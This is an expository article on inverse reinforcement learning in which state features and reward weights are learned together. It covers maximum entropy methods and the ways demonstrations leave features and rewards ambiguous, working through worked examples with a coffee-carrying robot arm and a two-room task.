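# Learning state features and rewards together in inverse reinforcement learning

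## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what changes when the features are unknown?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, a learner observes a demonstrator, which may be a person or another machine, and looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrator's behaviour.

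One reason to infer a reward rather than copy the behaviour is that conditions change. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a slight change in the environment, such as noisier motion, can make a copied policy useless while the reward behind it still applies. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish between learning how a demonstrator acts and learning why. The reward could also be written by hand. Arora and Doshi note that a rough version is good enough in many domains, but that others demand much trial and error or a delicate balance between conflicting aims. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng, though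 competent drivers, did not believe they could state how much weight to give each.

Classical IRL methods make the problem manageable by assuming that someone has already listed the features of a situation that the reward depends on. The method then only has to estimate how much each feature counts. Methods that learn features and rewards together drop this assumption.

For example, a robot arm might have to carry a cup of coffee across a table with an open laptop in the way. A demonstrator guides the arm a few times, steering the cup around the laptop. In the simulated version of this task in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), each state consists of 97 numbers: the positions and angles of the robot's joints, and the positions and orientations of the objects. The preference depends only on the horizontal distance between the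 robot's hand and the laptop. Learning this preference is easy if that distance is already one of the method's features, but otherwise the method must construct the distance from the 97 numbers, using only a handful of demonstrations.

### The Markov decision process and its inverse

The standard model of the demonstrator's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for the next state given the current state and action, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward r. For the coffee robot, a state describes the arm, the cup and the table, an action is a small movement, and P includes the chance that the arm slips. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

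A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards along the trajectories it produces, and solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest value. Arora and Doshi define the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains a set D of demonstrated trajectories, given the MDP without its reward. This definition needs a criterion for "best explains", because many rewards, including one that is zero everywhere, make the same behaviour optimal.

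### Linear rewards and feature matching

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

Here φ is the feature map, which turns a state into d numbers, and w is the vector of reward weights. (The features may also depend on the action, which changes nothing of substance.) Since the weights stay the same over time, they come out of the sum that defines a policy's value:

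E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted sum of each feature along the policy's trajectories. For the coffee robot, these might be the expected number of steps and the expected time the cup spends above the laptop. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are.

This gives a way to imitate the demonstrator without identifying the reward. Suppose that the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's, μ_D. Then, for any weight vector of length at most 1,

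|w·μ(π) − w·μ_D| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_D‖ ≤ ε

and the learner does nearly as well as the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for such a policy by repetition. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the pool, and stops once the margin falls below ε. In a driving simulator they demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. With 15 features for the lane and the distance to the nearest car, the algorithm reproduced all five, though only by a qualitative comparison, since no true reward existed to score against.

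The guarantee covers behaviour but not the weights, which may be wrong, and it assumes that the features are correct. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) identifies a hidden assumption that the learner also knows how to scale the features. If the distance to the laptop is in millimetres and everything else is in metres, the gap ‖μ(π) − μ_D‖ will be almost entirely a gap in laptop distance.

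### Maximum entropy IRL

Many policies can share the same feature expectations, and feature matching does not choose among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the choice with the principle of maximum entropy. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's features, theirs is the most spread out, so that it favours no trajectory beyond what the matching requires. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has a simple form:

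p(τ|w) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

Here f(τ) is the sum of the feature vectors along the trajectory τ (Ziebart and colleagues leave out the discount), and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal reward have equal probability, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. This treats the demonstrator as good at the task but fallible, which fits real data better than assuming perfect optimality.

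The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

∇L(w) = f_D − Σ p(τ|w) f(τ)

which is the demonstrator's average features minus the model's expected features. If the demonstrator shows less of a feature than the model expects, its weight goes down, and if more, it goes up. At the optimum the two agree, so maximum entropy IRL is also a form of feature matching. With fixed features and certain outcomes the problem has no false peaks, and following the gradient leads to the best weights.

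A small invented case makes this concrete. Suppose that the robot has three routes, and that the demonstrator carries ten cups.

| Route | Steps | Over the laptop? | Cups carried | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | yes | 1 | 10% |
| Short detour | 6 | no | 8 | 80% |
| Long detour | 8 | no | 1 | 10% |

The features are the number of steps and an indicator for passing over the laptop. With both weights at zero, each route has probability one third, so the model's expected counts are 6 steps and 0.33 laptop crossings. The demonstrator averages 6 steps and 0.1 crossings. The gradient is therefore (0, −0.23), and the first update lowers only the laptop weight. That makes the straight route less likely, which raises the expected number of steps above 6, and the weight on steps then starts to fall too. The weights converge to about −1.04 per step and −4.16 for crossing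 the laptop. Crossing the laptop is thus penalized as much as four extra steps, and the learner can apply the same weights on a different table.

Real problems have too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected features in two passes. The backward pass starts at the end of the trajectories and computes the probability of each action in each state. The forward pass starts at the initial state and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state under the model. The visit counts times the features give the second term of the gradient.

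When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 model is only an approximation. Its backward pass averages the exponentials of future rewards, so a lucky outcome counts for too much. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the most popular formulation of IRL, corrects this. It models the demonstrator with a soft-optimal policy, the policy that maximises expected discounted reward plus the entropy of its actions:

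Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]
V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)
π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Better actions are more likely, but none is certain. The gradient is still the demonstrator's feature expectations minus those of the soft-optimal policy for the current weights.

The "soft" value V matters because it reflects how many good routes follow an action, as well as how good the best one is. Ziebart and colleagues compare their model with one that bases each action's probability only on the best route that follows it. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turn, that model gives 25% to each of those two and 50% to the third. The soft value adds log 2 to the shared turn, which makes all three routes equally likely.

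### What the given features do

Choosing φ settles much of what would otherwise have to be learned, because once φ is fixed, the learner can only consider rewards that are weighted sums of the given features. These rewards, the span of φ, are usually a tiny part of all possible rewards.

In their main experiment, Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and learned a reward from GPS records of 25 taxi drivers. A separate value for each segment would have meant over 300,000 unknowns, so they used a reward with 22 features, which covered the type of road, its speed, its number of lanes, and the turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. The gain is moderate,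 but the same few weights applied to every destination, including trips along streets that a given driver had never used.

Abbeel and Ng put the saving into a theorem. For their algorithm to come within ε of the demonstrator with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2d / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2d/δ)

trajectories. The number of features d appears in the bound, and the number of states does not. Their test case was a grid of 16,384 cells, divided into 64 blocks with one feature per block. A few trajectories brought the learner close to the demonstrator's performance, far fewer than methods that copied actions needed, and fewer still sufficed when the learner knew in advance which blocks carried reward. Ziebart and colleagues state a gentler dependence for the error in estimated feature expectations, on the logarithm of the number of features. On that bound, a somewhat longer list costs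 little.

One way to avoid choosing features is to use one indicator for each state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Abbeel and Ng note that a separate feature for every state and action makes fully general rewards learnable. However, nothing learned about one state then carries over to another. For a state that the demonstrator never visits, the gradient is zero minus the model's expected visits, so fitting lowers that state's weight whenever the model might go there, whether the spot holds a laptop or a napkin. If someone moves the laptop, the penalty stays on the empty patch of table. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) argues that features generalise better than a direct map from states to rewards, and that they let a learned reward transfer between scenarios that share the same features.

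A missing feature causes a different problem. If we remove the laptop indicator from the three-route example, only the number of steps is left. The model's probabilities must then rise steadily with route length, fall steadily with it, or stay level, so no weight can make the six-step route the most likely. The best-fitting weight is zero, because the demonstrator and an indifferent model both average six steps. With that weight, the model matches the demonstrator's average step count exactly, but it sends the cup over the laptop one time in three, while the demonstrator did so one time in ten. More demonstrations in the same proportions would not change the weight.

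Abbeel and Ng also bound the learner's shortfall when the true reward lies outside the span of the features. If the true reward is w·φ(s) plus a leftover term, the learner's policy falls short of the demonstrator's by at most an amount proportional to the largest leftover. This guarantee is reassuring when the leftovers are small. But if the features omit the laptop, the leftover term contains the main thing the demonstrator was trying to show, and the bound allows a large shortfall.

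Even when the raw state contains the missing information, a linear reward may be unable to use it. The 97 numbers in Peng and colleagues' task include the positions of the hand and the laptop, but the distance between two points is not a weighted sum of their coordinates. A linear reward on the raw state therefore cannot express "stay away from the laptop" for every position of the hand and laptop. Feature lists can also have faults other than omission. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes feature sets that lack something relevant, track something irrelevant, or describe the right thing at the wrong level, such as "laptop" where the user meant all electronics.

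### The joint problem

Abbeel and Ng closed their paper by naming automatic feature construction as an important open problem. The natural way to state it is to keep the maximum entropy model and treat φ as a second unknown:

maximise p(D | φ, w) over both φ and w

Peng and colleagues start from the probability of φ and w given the demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(D|φ,w) · p(w|φ) · p(φ), so the two statements agree if the learner has no prior preference among features or weights. A learner can use p(φ) to favour some feature maps in advance, such as simple ones or ones people commonly care about. With few demonstrations, the prior can determine the result.

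In the coffee example, with step count as the only feature, the best weights give the ten carries a log-likelihood of −10.99. Adding the laptop indicator and refitting raises it to −6.39. Reweighting the step count alone could not have produced this gain, and a search over features can use gains like it as a signal.

A common way to learn the features φ and the weights w together is to alternate between them. The learner improves w with φ fixed, which is ordinary maximum entropy IRL, then improves φ with w fixed by adding or altering a feature, and repeats. Peng and colleagues and the 2026 paper on representation editing both use this approach.

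The feature step is harder than the weight step. The weight step has a formula for its gradient and, in the simplest setting, a single peak. The feature step is a search over functions, and because the reward depends on the product of φ and w, the joint problem can have several peaks even where the weight step has one. Holding w strictly fixed also causes a problem, because a new feature starts with a weight of zero and so has no effect on the likelihood, however relevant it is. A method therefore needs another way to judge whether the feature is worth adding, such as the improvement after refitting, or a comparison between what the demonstrator did and what the robot would do under the current reward. Peng and colleagues use such a comparison.

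### Three meanings of "state representation"

Papers on this subject often describe learning a "state representation", which may mean φ (the features on which the reward depends), features that predict what happens next, or the internal features of a network that computes a policy or a value.

The features that matter for reward can differ from those that matter for predicting dynamics. A laptop and a hardback book of the same size are the same obstacle to a model that predicts the arm's motion, but the demonstrator cares a lot which of them the coffee passes over. Conversely, friction in the elbow joint matters greatly for predicting the next state, but the demonstrator may not care about it.

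Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) build a method on this distinction in *ConTraIRL*. They train one network to represent the dynamics, such as friction or motor strength, and another to represent the goal, such as a place to reach or a speed to hold. They test the method on four simulated control benchmarks, using combinations of dynamics and goals that were not paired in the training data, and report higher returns than the other methods they tried. Labels supplied by the environment for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task help separate the two representations. The learned reward still depends on the dynamics, because it measures how closely the robot's states resemble the demonstrator's and so adds a term from each network.

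Features for a policy or a value function serve a different purpose from features for a reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a state can have a low immediate reward but a high value if it usually leads to good states. Similarly, a cup drifting towards the laptop may have the same reward as a cup standing still, because it has not reached the laptop yet, but its prospects are worse. A network that estimates value must distinguish between the two, although a reward function need not.

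Successor features make the relation exact. For a given policy, the successor features ψ(s,a) are the expected discounted sum of future features after taking action a in state s. If the reward is w·φ, the policy's ordinary action value, without the entropy bonus, is

Q(s,a) = w·ψ(s,a)

The weights are the same as in the reward, but ψ also depends on the dynamics, the discount and the policy, while φ does not. If the arm moves more slowly or follows a different policy, ψ changes and φ stays the same. A network trained to predict the demonstrator's actions may therefore learn something much closer to ψ than to φ, and predict those actions very well, without having isolated anything that would still be correct on a different robot.

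## Can demonstrations determine the features at all?

Unlimited observation of one demonstrator in one environment would give the exact probability of each action in every state the demonstrator reaches. These probabilities would still not determine the features, and they usually would not determine the reward either.

Four separate ambiguities stand in the way:

- **Potential shaping:** rewards that differ by a shaping term produce the same behaviour.
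- **Feature mixing:** different features, with different weights, can add up to the same reward.
- **Collapse:** a single feature can do the work of a whole list.
- **Coverage:** rewards in places the demonstrator never reaches have no effect on what the learner sees.

Shaping and coverage cause trouble even when someone has supplied the features. Mixing and collapse arise only when the learner has to find them.

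### Potential shaping

A soft-optimal demonstrator chooses each action with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

and therefore

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

The learner knows π, γ and the dynamics, but not V, which depends on the reward it is looking for. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the demonstrator's behaviour does not restrict V. The learner can insert any function of the state for V, and the formula returns a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

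With a reward built this way, Q(s,a) equals log π(a|s) + V(s). The soft value, log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), is then V(s) + log Σ_a π(a|s), which equals V(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. The chosen V therefore satisfies the equation that defines the soft value, and that equation has only one solution because γ is below 1. The soft-optimal policy for the new reward is then exp(Q − V), which is the demonstrator's policy π.

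Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves one free number for each state.

Any two rewards from the formula differ by a potential-shaping term, h(s) − γE[h(s')], where h is the difference between the two choices of V. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. For a soft-optimal demonstrator in a known environment, the formula also implies the converse, that no other change to the reward leaves the policy unchanged.

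Adding a constant c to every reward is the simplest case, with h = c/(1−γ). This holds for tasks that never end, but on the coffee routes, where a shorter trip ends the task sooner, a penalty per step does affect behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) allow for this by requiring h to be zero in terminal states.

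A demonstrator that always takes the best action leaves even more undetermined. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives as one reason that multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which actions are best. Noise in the demonstrator's choices helps, because the frequency of worse actions shows how much worse they are, provided the learner knows how noisy the demonstrator is. Otherwise, the learner can't distinguish a large reward with a noisy demonstrator from a smaller reward with a less noisy one.

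An invented example shows what shaping means for features. There are two rooms, and at each step the demonstrator chooses which room to be in next. The discount factor is 0.5. The possible transitions are 1→1, 1→2, 2→1 and 2→2, so a feature or a reward is a list of four numbers in that order. Consider two features:

- entering room 2, which includes staying there: (0, 1, 0, 1)
- starting the step in room 2: (0, 0, 1, 1)

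A reward of 1 for entering room 2 and a reward of 2 for starting a step there produce exactly the same behaviour. With either reward, the demonstrator chooses room 2 with probability 73%, whichever room it is in. The two are equivalent because a demonstrator that enters room 2 starts the next step there, and with γ = 0.5 a reward of 2 one step later is worth 1 now.

The first feature minus twice the second is (0, 1, −2, −1), which is the shaping term with h = (0, −2). For the transition 1→2, h(1) − 0.5·h(2) = 0 + 1 = 1. The demonstrator's choices depend only on the weight on entering plus half the weight on starting. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, −4) therefore fit equally well, although the third pair describes a demonstrator who likes entering room 2 but hates being there.

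If the true reward were (0, 1, −2, −1) itself, the demonstrator would choose between the rooms at random. Going from room 1 to room 2, for example, earns 1 now but loses exactly 1 later. The rewards would therefore be undetectable from the demonstrator's behaviour, even though they are substantial.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how Q combines immediate rewards with preferences over future states. A second environment with different dynamics or a different discount can often separate the two. A deadline can sometimes separate them too, as Kim and co-authors showed in 2021 for deterministic environments. Cao and colleagues extended this result to stochastic ones, assuming that the reward stays the same over time, the demonstrator plans up to a known last step, and the learner knows the reward for the final state. If the actions are also varied enough, the demonstrator's behaviour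 determines the reward up to a constant.

In the two-room example, a horizon of two choices is enough to tell the two rewards apart. At the last choice, a demonstrator rewarded for entering room 2 goes there 73% of the time. One rewarded for starting a step there chooses at random, because no step follows. At the first choice, the two behave identically. The learner needs many separate runs to detect this difference, and it has to know how far ahead the demonstrator was planning.

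### What changes when the features are known

Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features makes a model easier to fit but does not significantly change the problem. This is true if the reward can be any function of the features, but not if it must be a weighted sum of given features, because most shaping terms cannot be written as such a sum.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two weight vectors produce the same behaviour if and only if the reward built from their difference is a shaping term everywhere the demonstrator might go. If no combination of the features is a shaping term, the behaviour determines every weight. In an endless task, a constant feature is itself a shaping term, so the behaviour can't determine its weight.

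"Entering room 2" and "starting the step in room 2" fail the test as a pair. Replacing the second feature with "changing rooms", (0, 1, 1, 0), makes the weights recoverable. Any combination of entering and changing is zero on 1→1, so for it to equal a shaping term, h(1) must be zero. The other three transitions then fit a shaping term only if h(2) is also zero.

Suppose the true weights are 3 for entering room 2 and −1 for changing rooms, so that the reward is (0, 2, −1, 3). The demonstrator then moves from room 1 to room 2 about 92% of the time, and stays in room 2 about 99% of the time. The odds in favour of room 2 are 11.8 to 1 from room 1 and 86.9 to 1 from room 2. The two choices differ only in which option involves changing rooms. Changing counts against room 2 in the first case and against room 1 in the second, so the logarithms of the odds differ by twice the size of the weight on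 changing. They differ by 2, so that weight is −1. The demonstrator's overall preference for room 2 then gives the weight on entering it.

Successor features give another way to interpret the condition. For a shaping term, the expected discounted future total is the same whatever action the demonstrator takes. In the two rooms, the total of (0, 1, −2, −1) from room 2 is always −2. Staying for ever gives −1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − …, and leaving for good gives −2 at once. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this to compute a matrix from how much each feature's future total varies with the action. The weight directions that the matrix maps to zero are exactly the ones that behaviour cannot determine.

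These directions do not depend on the true weights, so a designer could check a list of features for them before collecting any demonstrations, though the paper does not put it this way. The check matters because shaping terms are easy to include by accident. For example, "progress towards the goal" is an obvious feature for a robot arm. If progress is the distance to the goal at the start of a step minus γ times the distance at the end, it is a shaping term with h equal to the distance, and demonstrations cannot determine its weight. Leaving out the factor γ causes nearly the same problem when γ is near 1.

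Passing the test means the weights can be recovered in principle, but it doesn't establish how many demonstrations that takes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. When outcomes are certain and the true reward lies in the span, the error also grows in proportion to the number of features, and no method can do better, up to logarithmic factors. Their error measure discounts directions with little influence on behaviour, so a weight that hardly affects the demonstrator's choices may still be far off. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly observe that the reward is easier to identify when there are fewer features.

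All of these results take φ as given. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention that the features may come from a pretrained network, but even then the network must be fixed before the weights are fitted.

### Feature mixing

Now let the learner choose φ as well. Take any invertible d × d matrix A, and replace the features φ by Aφ and the weights w by A⁻ᵀw, the transpose of A's inverse applied to w. Then

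(A⁻ᵀw)·(Aφ) = w·A⁻¹Aφ = w·φ

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, mixing the features with an invertible matrix and adjusting the weights to match leaves the reward unchanged in every state, reached or not, and in every environment. Demonstrations therefore can't distinguish the original features from the mixed ones, however many environments or demonstrators they cover, as long as every demonstrator's weights may change to match. For d features the matrix has d² entries, so specifying a mixture of the 22 features in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model takes 484 numbers.

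In the two rooms, write E for entering room 2 and C for changing rooms. The demonstrator's reward is 3E − C. But

3E − C = 3(E − C) + 2C

The right-hand side uses the features E − C and C, with weights 3 and 2. The feature E − C is (0, 0, −1, 1), which rewards staying in room 2 and penalises leaving it. The weight on changing rooms changes from −1 to +2, but the reward on each of the four transitions stays the same.

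Whether the demonstrator dislikes changing rooms depends on the other feature. If that feature is E, "entering room 2", then changing rooms while E stays fixed lowers the reward by 1. If it is E − C, changing rooms raises the reward by 2, because E − C is now held fixed instead of E. A weight describes how the reward changes when one feature varies and the others do not, so its size and sign depend on the other features in the list. Regression coefficients change in the same way when someone redefines one of the variables.

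When the features are known, a weight can be interpreted because someone has already chosen the other features. When a method learns the features, the demonstrations don't support reading a negative weight as a dislike. A rule such as a preference for sparse weights can select one version of the features and weights, but that choice then comes from the rule rather than the demonstrated behaviour.

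Mixing otherwise does little harm. The features Aφ have the same span as φ, so the learner can express the same rewards with either.

### Collapse

Mixing preserves the number of features, but the likelihood does not determine even that. If (φ, w) explains the demonstrations, so does a single feature equal to the reward, φ' = w·φ, with a weight of 1. Both produce the same policy and fit the data equally well, so maximising p(D | φ, w) does not favour the original features over the single one.

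Features are useful because they can describe many rewards, one for each weight vector. But a single demonstrator has only one weight vector, and its behaviour depends on the features only through one weighted sum. Even complete knowledge of its reward would therefore supply only one direction in the d-dimensional space of features. This follows from the algebra, though none of the identifiability papers state it. For example, if a demonstrator cares about the laptop, the speed of the arm and the tilt of the cup, the learner could recover their weighted sum without finding out that it has three parts. Demonstrators with different goals could reveal more about the features.

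A single demonstrator can reveal at most one direction, and shaping may make even that direction ambiguous. In Cao and colleagues' formula, the learner can set V to zero everywhere and obtain r(s,a) = log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe this reward as myopic, because it already includes all the planning behind the demonstrator's choices and an agent that follows it gains nothing from looking ahead.

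The table gives four descriptions of the same demonstrator in the two-room example. All four produce the same policy.

| Features | Weights | Reward on 1→1, 1→2, 2→1, 2→2 |
|---|---|---|
| E, C | 3, −1 | 0, 2, −1, 3 |
| E − C, C | 3, 2 | 0, 2, −1, 3 |
| The reward itself | 1 | 0, 2, −1, 3 |
| Log-probability of the action | 1 | −2.55, −0.08, −4.48, −0.01 |

The last row is the most troubling for a method that learns features with a flexible network. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, if the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of some class of policies, a standard form of maximum causal entropy IRL is equivalent to fitting those policies directly to the demonstrated actions. By extension, a feature network flexible enough to represent log π could end up just copying the demonstrations, and the fit would look perfect. The theorem doesn't settle whether networks do this in practice,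 which is an empirical question.

Unrestricted features also hide mistakes about how the demonstrator behaves. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that simple models of how people turn preferences into actions are always wrong to some degree. For example, most IRL methods assume a constant γ, but there is evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically. Such an error may show up as a poor fit when the list of features is fixed, but not when features are unrestricted, because the formula of Cao and colleagues gives a reward that exactly fits any policy that gives each action some probability. If the demonstrator carries the cup to the left out of habit, the learner can always invent a feature that makes going left rewarding.

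Skalse and Abate also describe a related result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who studied learning the reward together with a model of how the demonstrator chooses. They found that a learner biased towards joint simplicity always has degenerate solutions available. Learning the reward together with the feature map poses a similar difficulty, because when two unknowns jointly explain one set of data, a useless split between them can fit as well as the right one.

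### Coverage

A soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability, so an unlimited record of its behavior eventually includes every state reachable from the starting states, but no others. Cao and colleagues note that the learner cannot identify the reward of an unreachable state, since the demonstrations contain no choices made there.

Unreachable states are often the ones that matter. Suppose the laptop stands at the left end of the table in every demonstration, and the arm cannot move it. The robot's state includes the laptop's position, so states with the laptop in the middle or on the right exist, but no sequence of actions reaches them. The features "distance to the laptop" and "distance to the left end of the table" have the same value in every state the demonstrator visits. The learner therefore cannot determine which one the demonstrator cares about, however many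 demonstrations it gets with the laptop on the left.

Known features reduce the problem but do not remove it. If the list contains only the distance to the laptop, the learner extends the penalty correctly to new positions, because the designer has already ruled out the other distance. If both distances are on the list, the learner can separate their weights only as well as the demonstrations separate the two distances. If the learner builds its own features, the form of the feature map, not the demonstrations, determines the reward in unseen states.

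Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour combine coverage and shaping in one theorem. Two rewards lead to the same distribution over trajectories exactly when their difference is a shaping term plus a leftover that is zero wherever the demonstrator goes. The theorem extends earlier results of this kind from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones, such as the 97 numbers of Peng and colleagues' coffee task, provided that the rewards are bounded and the task has a fixed length. In a continuous space, the ambiguity is a free function of the state at each time step, rather than the free number per state in a finite problem.

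Their theorem lets the reward change from one step to the next, which explains why the shaping ambiguity persists even though the task has a deadline. In Kim and co-authors' setting, a deadline was enough to remove the ambiguity.

Finite records make coverage worse. In the two-room example, the demonstrator leaves room 2 about 1.1% of the time. A thousand choices in room 2 would include around 11 exits, and the learner would have only those from which to learn the reward for leaving. A better demonstrator takes bad actions less often, so the record contains less information about them.

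*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which wider coverage is certain to help when demonstrators are nearly optimal rather than soft-optimal. One way to understand the condition is through a reward that assigns the same small positive value to every state and action somebody has already demonstrated, and zero elsewhere. This reward is useless as a description of the task, but it makes every demonstrator so far exactly optimal.

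Suppose there are m such state-action pairs and each has reward 1/m. Under this reward, a new demonstrator who spends a share α of the time outside them falls short of the maximum by α/m. The paper requires the new demonstrator's actual shortfall to be less than α/m, and a learner that knows this can reject the reward. Visiting new state-action pairs is not enough, since a poor demonstrator might visit them by mistake.

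### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Whether any of this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate point out that recovering the demonstrator's real preferences is essential if the aim is to understand what somebody wants, but not if the aim is imitation.

Skalse and colleagues make this precise. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward R into what the learner observes, such as a policy. A use of the reward is another function g, such as the policy that a robot should follow. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

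f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. In words, any two rewards that the data cannot separate must lead to the same result. The framework also rules out one kind of hope. Whatever a learner computes from an ambiguous object inherits the ambiguity, so no cleverer algorithm can extract from the policy a distinction that the policy does not contain.

S'-redistribution, one of the reward transformations that Skalse and colleagues list, shows how a change of environment can make a harmless ambiguity harmful. The reward here depends on the outcome s' as well as on the state and action. The demonstrator's policy depends only on the average reward over outcomes, so the learner can move reward from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same.

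Suppose the coffee robot spills the coffee on 10% of fast movements and never on slow ones. A penalty of 10 for each spill averages 1 per fast movement, the same as a penalty of 1 for each fast movement, so the demonstrator behaves identically under both. A learner could adopt either "spilled" or "moving fast" as its feature, and the choice makes no difference on the same robot. On a robot with a steadier grip, which spills on only 1% of fast movements, the average penalty for moving fast falls to 0.1 with the first feature and stays at 1 with the second.

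Shaping has a similar limitation. Skalse and colleagues recall that a shaping term attached to the actual transition from s to s' preserves optimal policies in every environment with the same discount. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the shaping term must be averaged over s' under the original dynamics. When the dynamics change, this average is generally no longer a shaping term, and it starts to influence behaviour.

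The next table applies the same test to the four ambiguities, assuming the learner has unlimited data from one soft-optimal demonstrator. The entries are deductions from the results above, and none of the papers reports them.

| Use of what was learned | Shaping | Mixing | Collapse | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the behaviour in the same environment | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
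| Plan with new dynamics or a new discount | harmful in general | harmless | harmless if the one feature is the true reward | harmful if new states become reachable |
| Read the weights as what the demonstrator cares about | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Use the features to learn a different goal in the same environment | harmless | harmless | harmful | harmless |

The first row shows why a good fit is weak evidence about features. None of the ambiguities matter in that case, so a method can score perfectly on held-out demonstrations from the same environment with any of the descriptions in the two-room table.

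The last row concerns reuse, the main practical reason for learning features. Suppose that a second demonstrator in the two rooms cares only about avoiding changes, with a reward of −C. A learner that kept E and C, or two independent mixtures of them, needs only to find new weights. A learner whose single feature is 3E − C can only rescale or negate it, which never gives −C, even after allowing for shaping, so it has to start again.

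## What extra assumptions or environments reduce the ambiguity?

Most known remedies deal with potential shaping, which is easier to remove than mixing or collapse. A learner can watch the demonstrator in a second environment, fix the reward by convention, assume the reward has a simple form, or average over all the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

### A second environment or discount factor

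In the two-room example, a reward of 1 for entering room 2 matches a reward of 2 for starting a step there only because the discount factor is 0.5. In general, the matching reward for starting there is 1/γ, or about 1.11 at γ = 0.9. At that discount factor, a demonstrator who earns 1 for entering room 2 still chooses it 73% of the time, while one who earns 2 for starting a step there chooses it 86% of the time. Observing behaviour at both discount factors therefore distinguishes the two features.

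If entering has weight w_E and starting has weight w_S, the log-odds in favour of room 2 are w_E + γw_S, where γ is the discount factor. A single value of γ gives one equation in two unknowns, and adding a second value makes it possible to solve for both weights.

The general argument works the same way. If the reward is the same in two environments, the formula for the consistent rewards must give the same answer in both:

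log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')]

The learner knows everything here except the soft values V₁ and V₂. With n states and k actions, it has nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if

h₁(s) − γ₁E₁[h₁(s')] = h₂(s) − γ₂E₂[h₂(s')] for all s and a

holds only when h₁ or h₂ is constant. They prove that behaviour in such a pair determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the condition in terms of shaping: the learner cannot identify the reward if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward.

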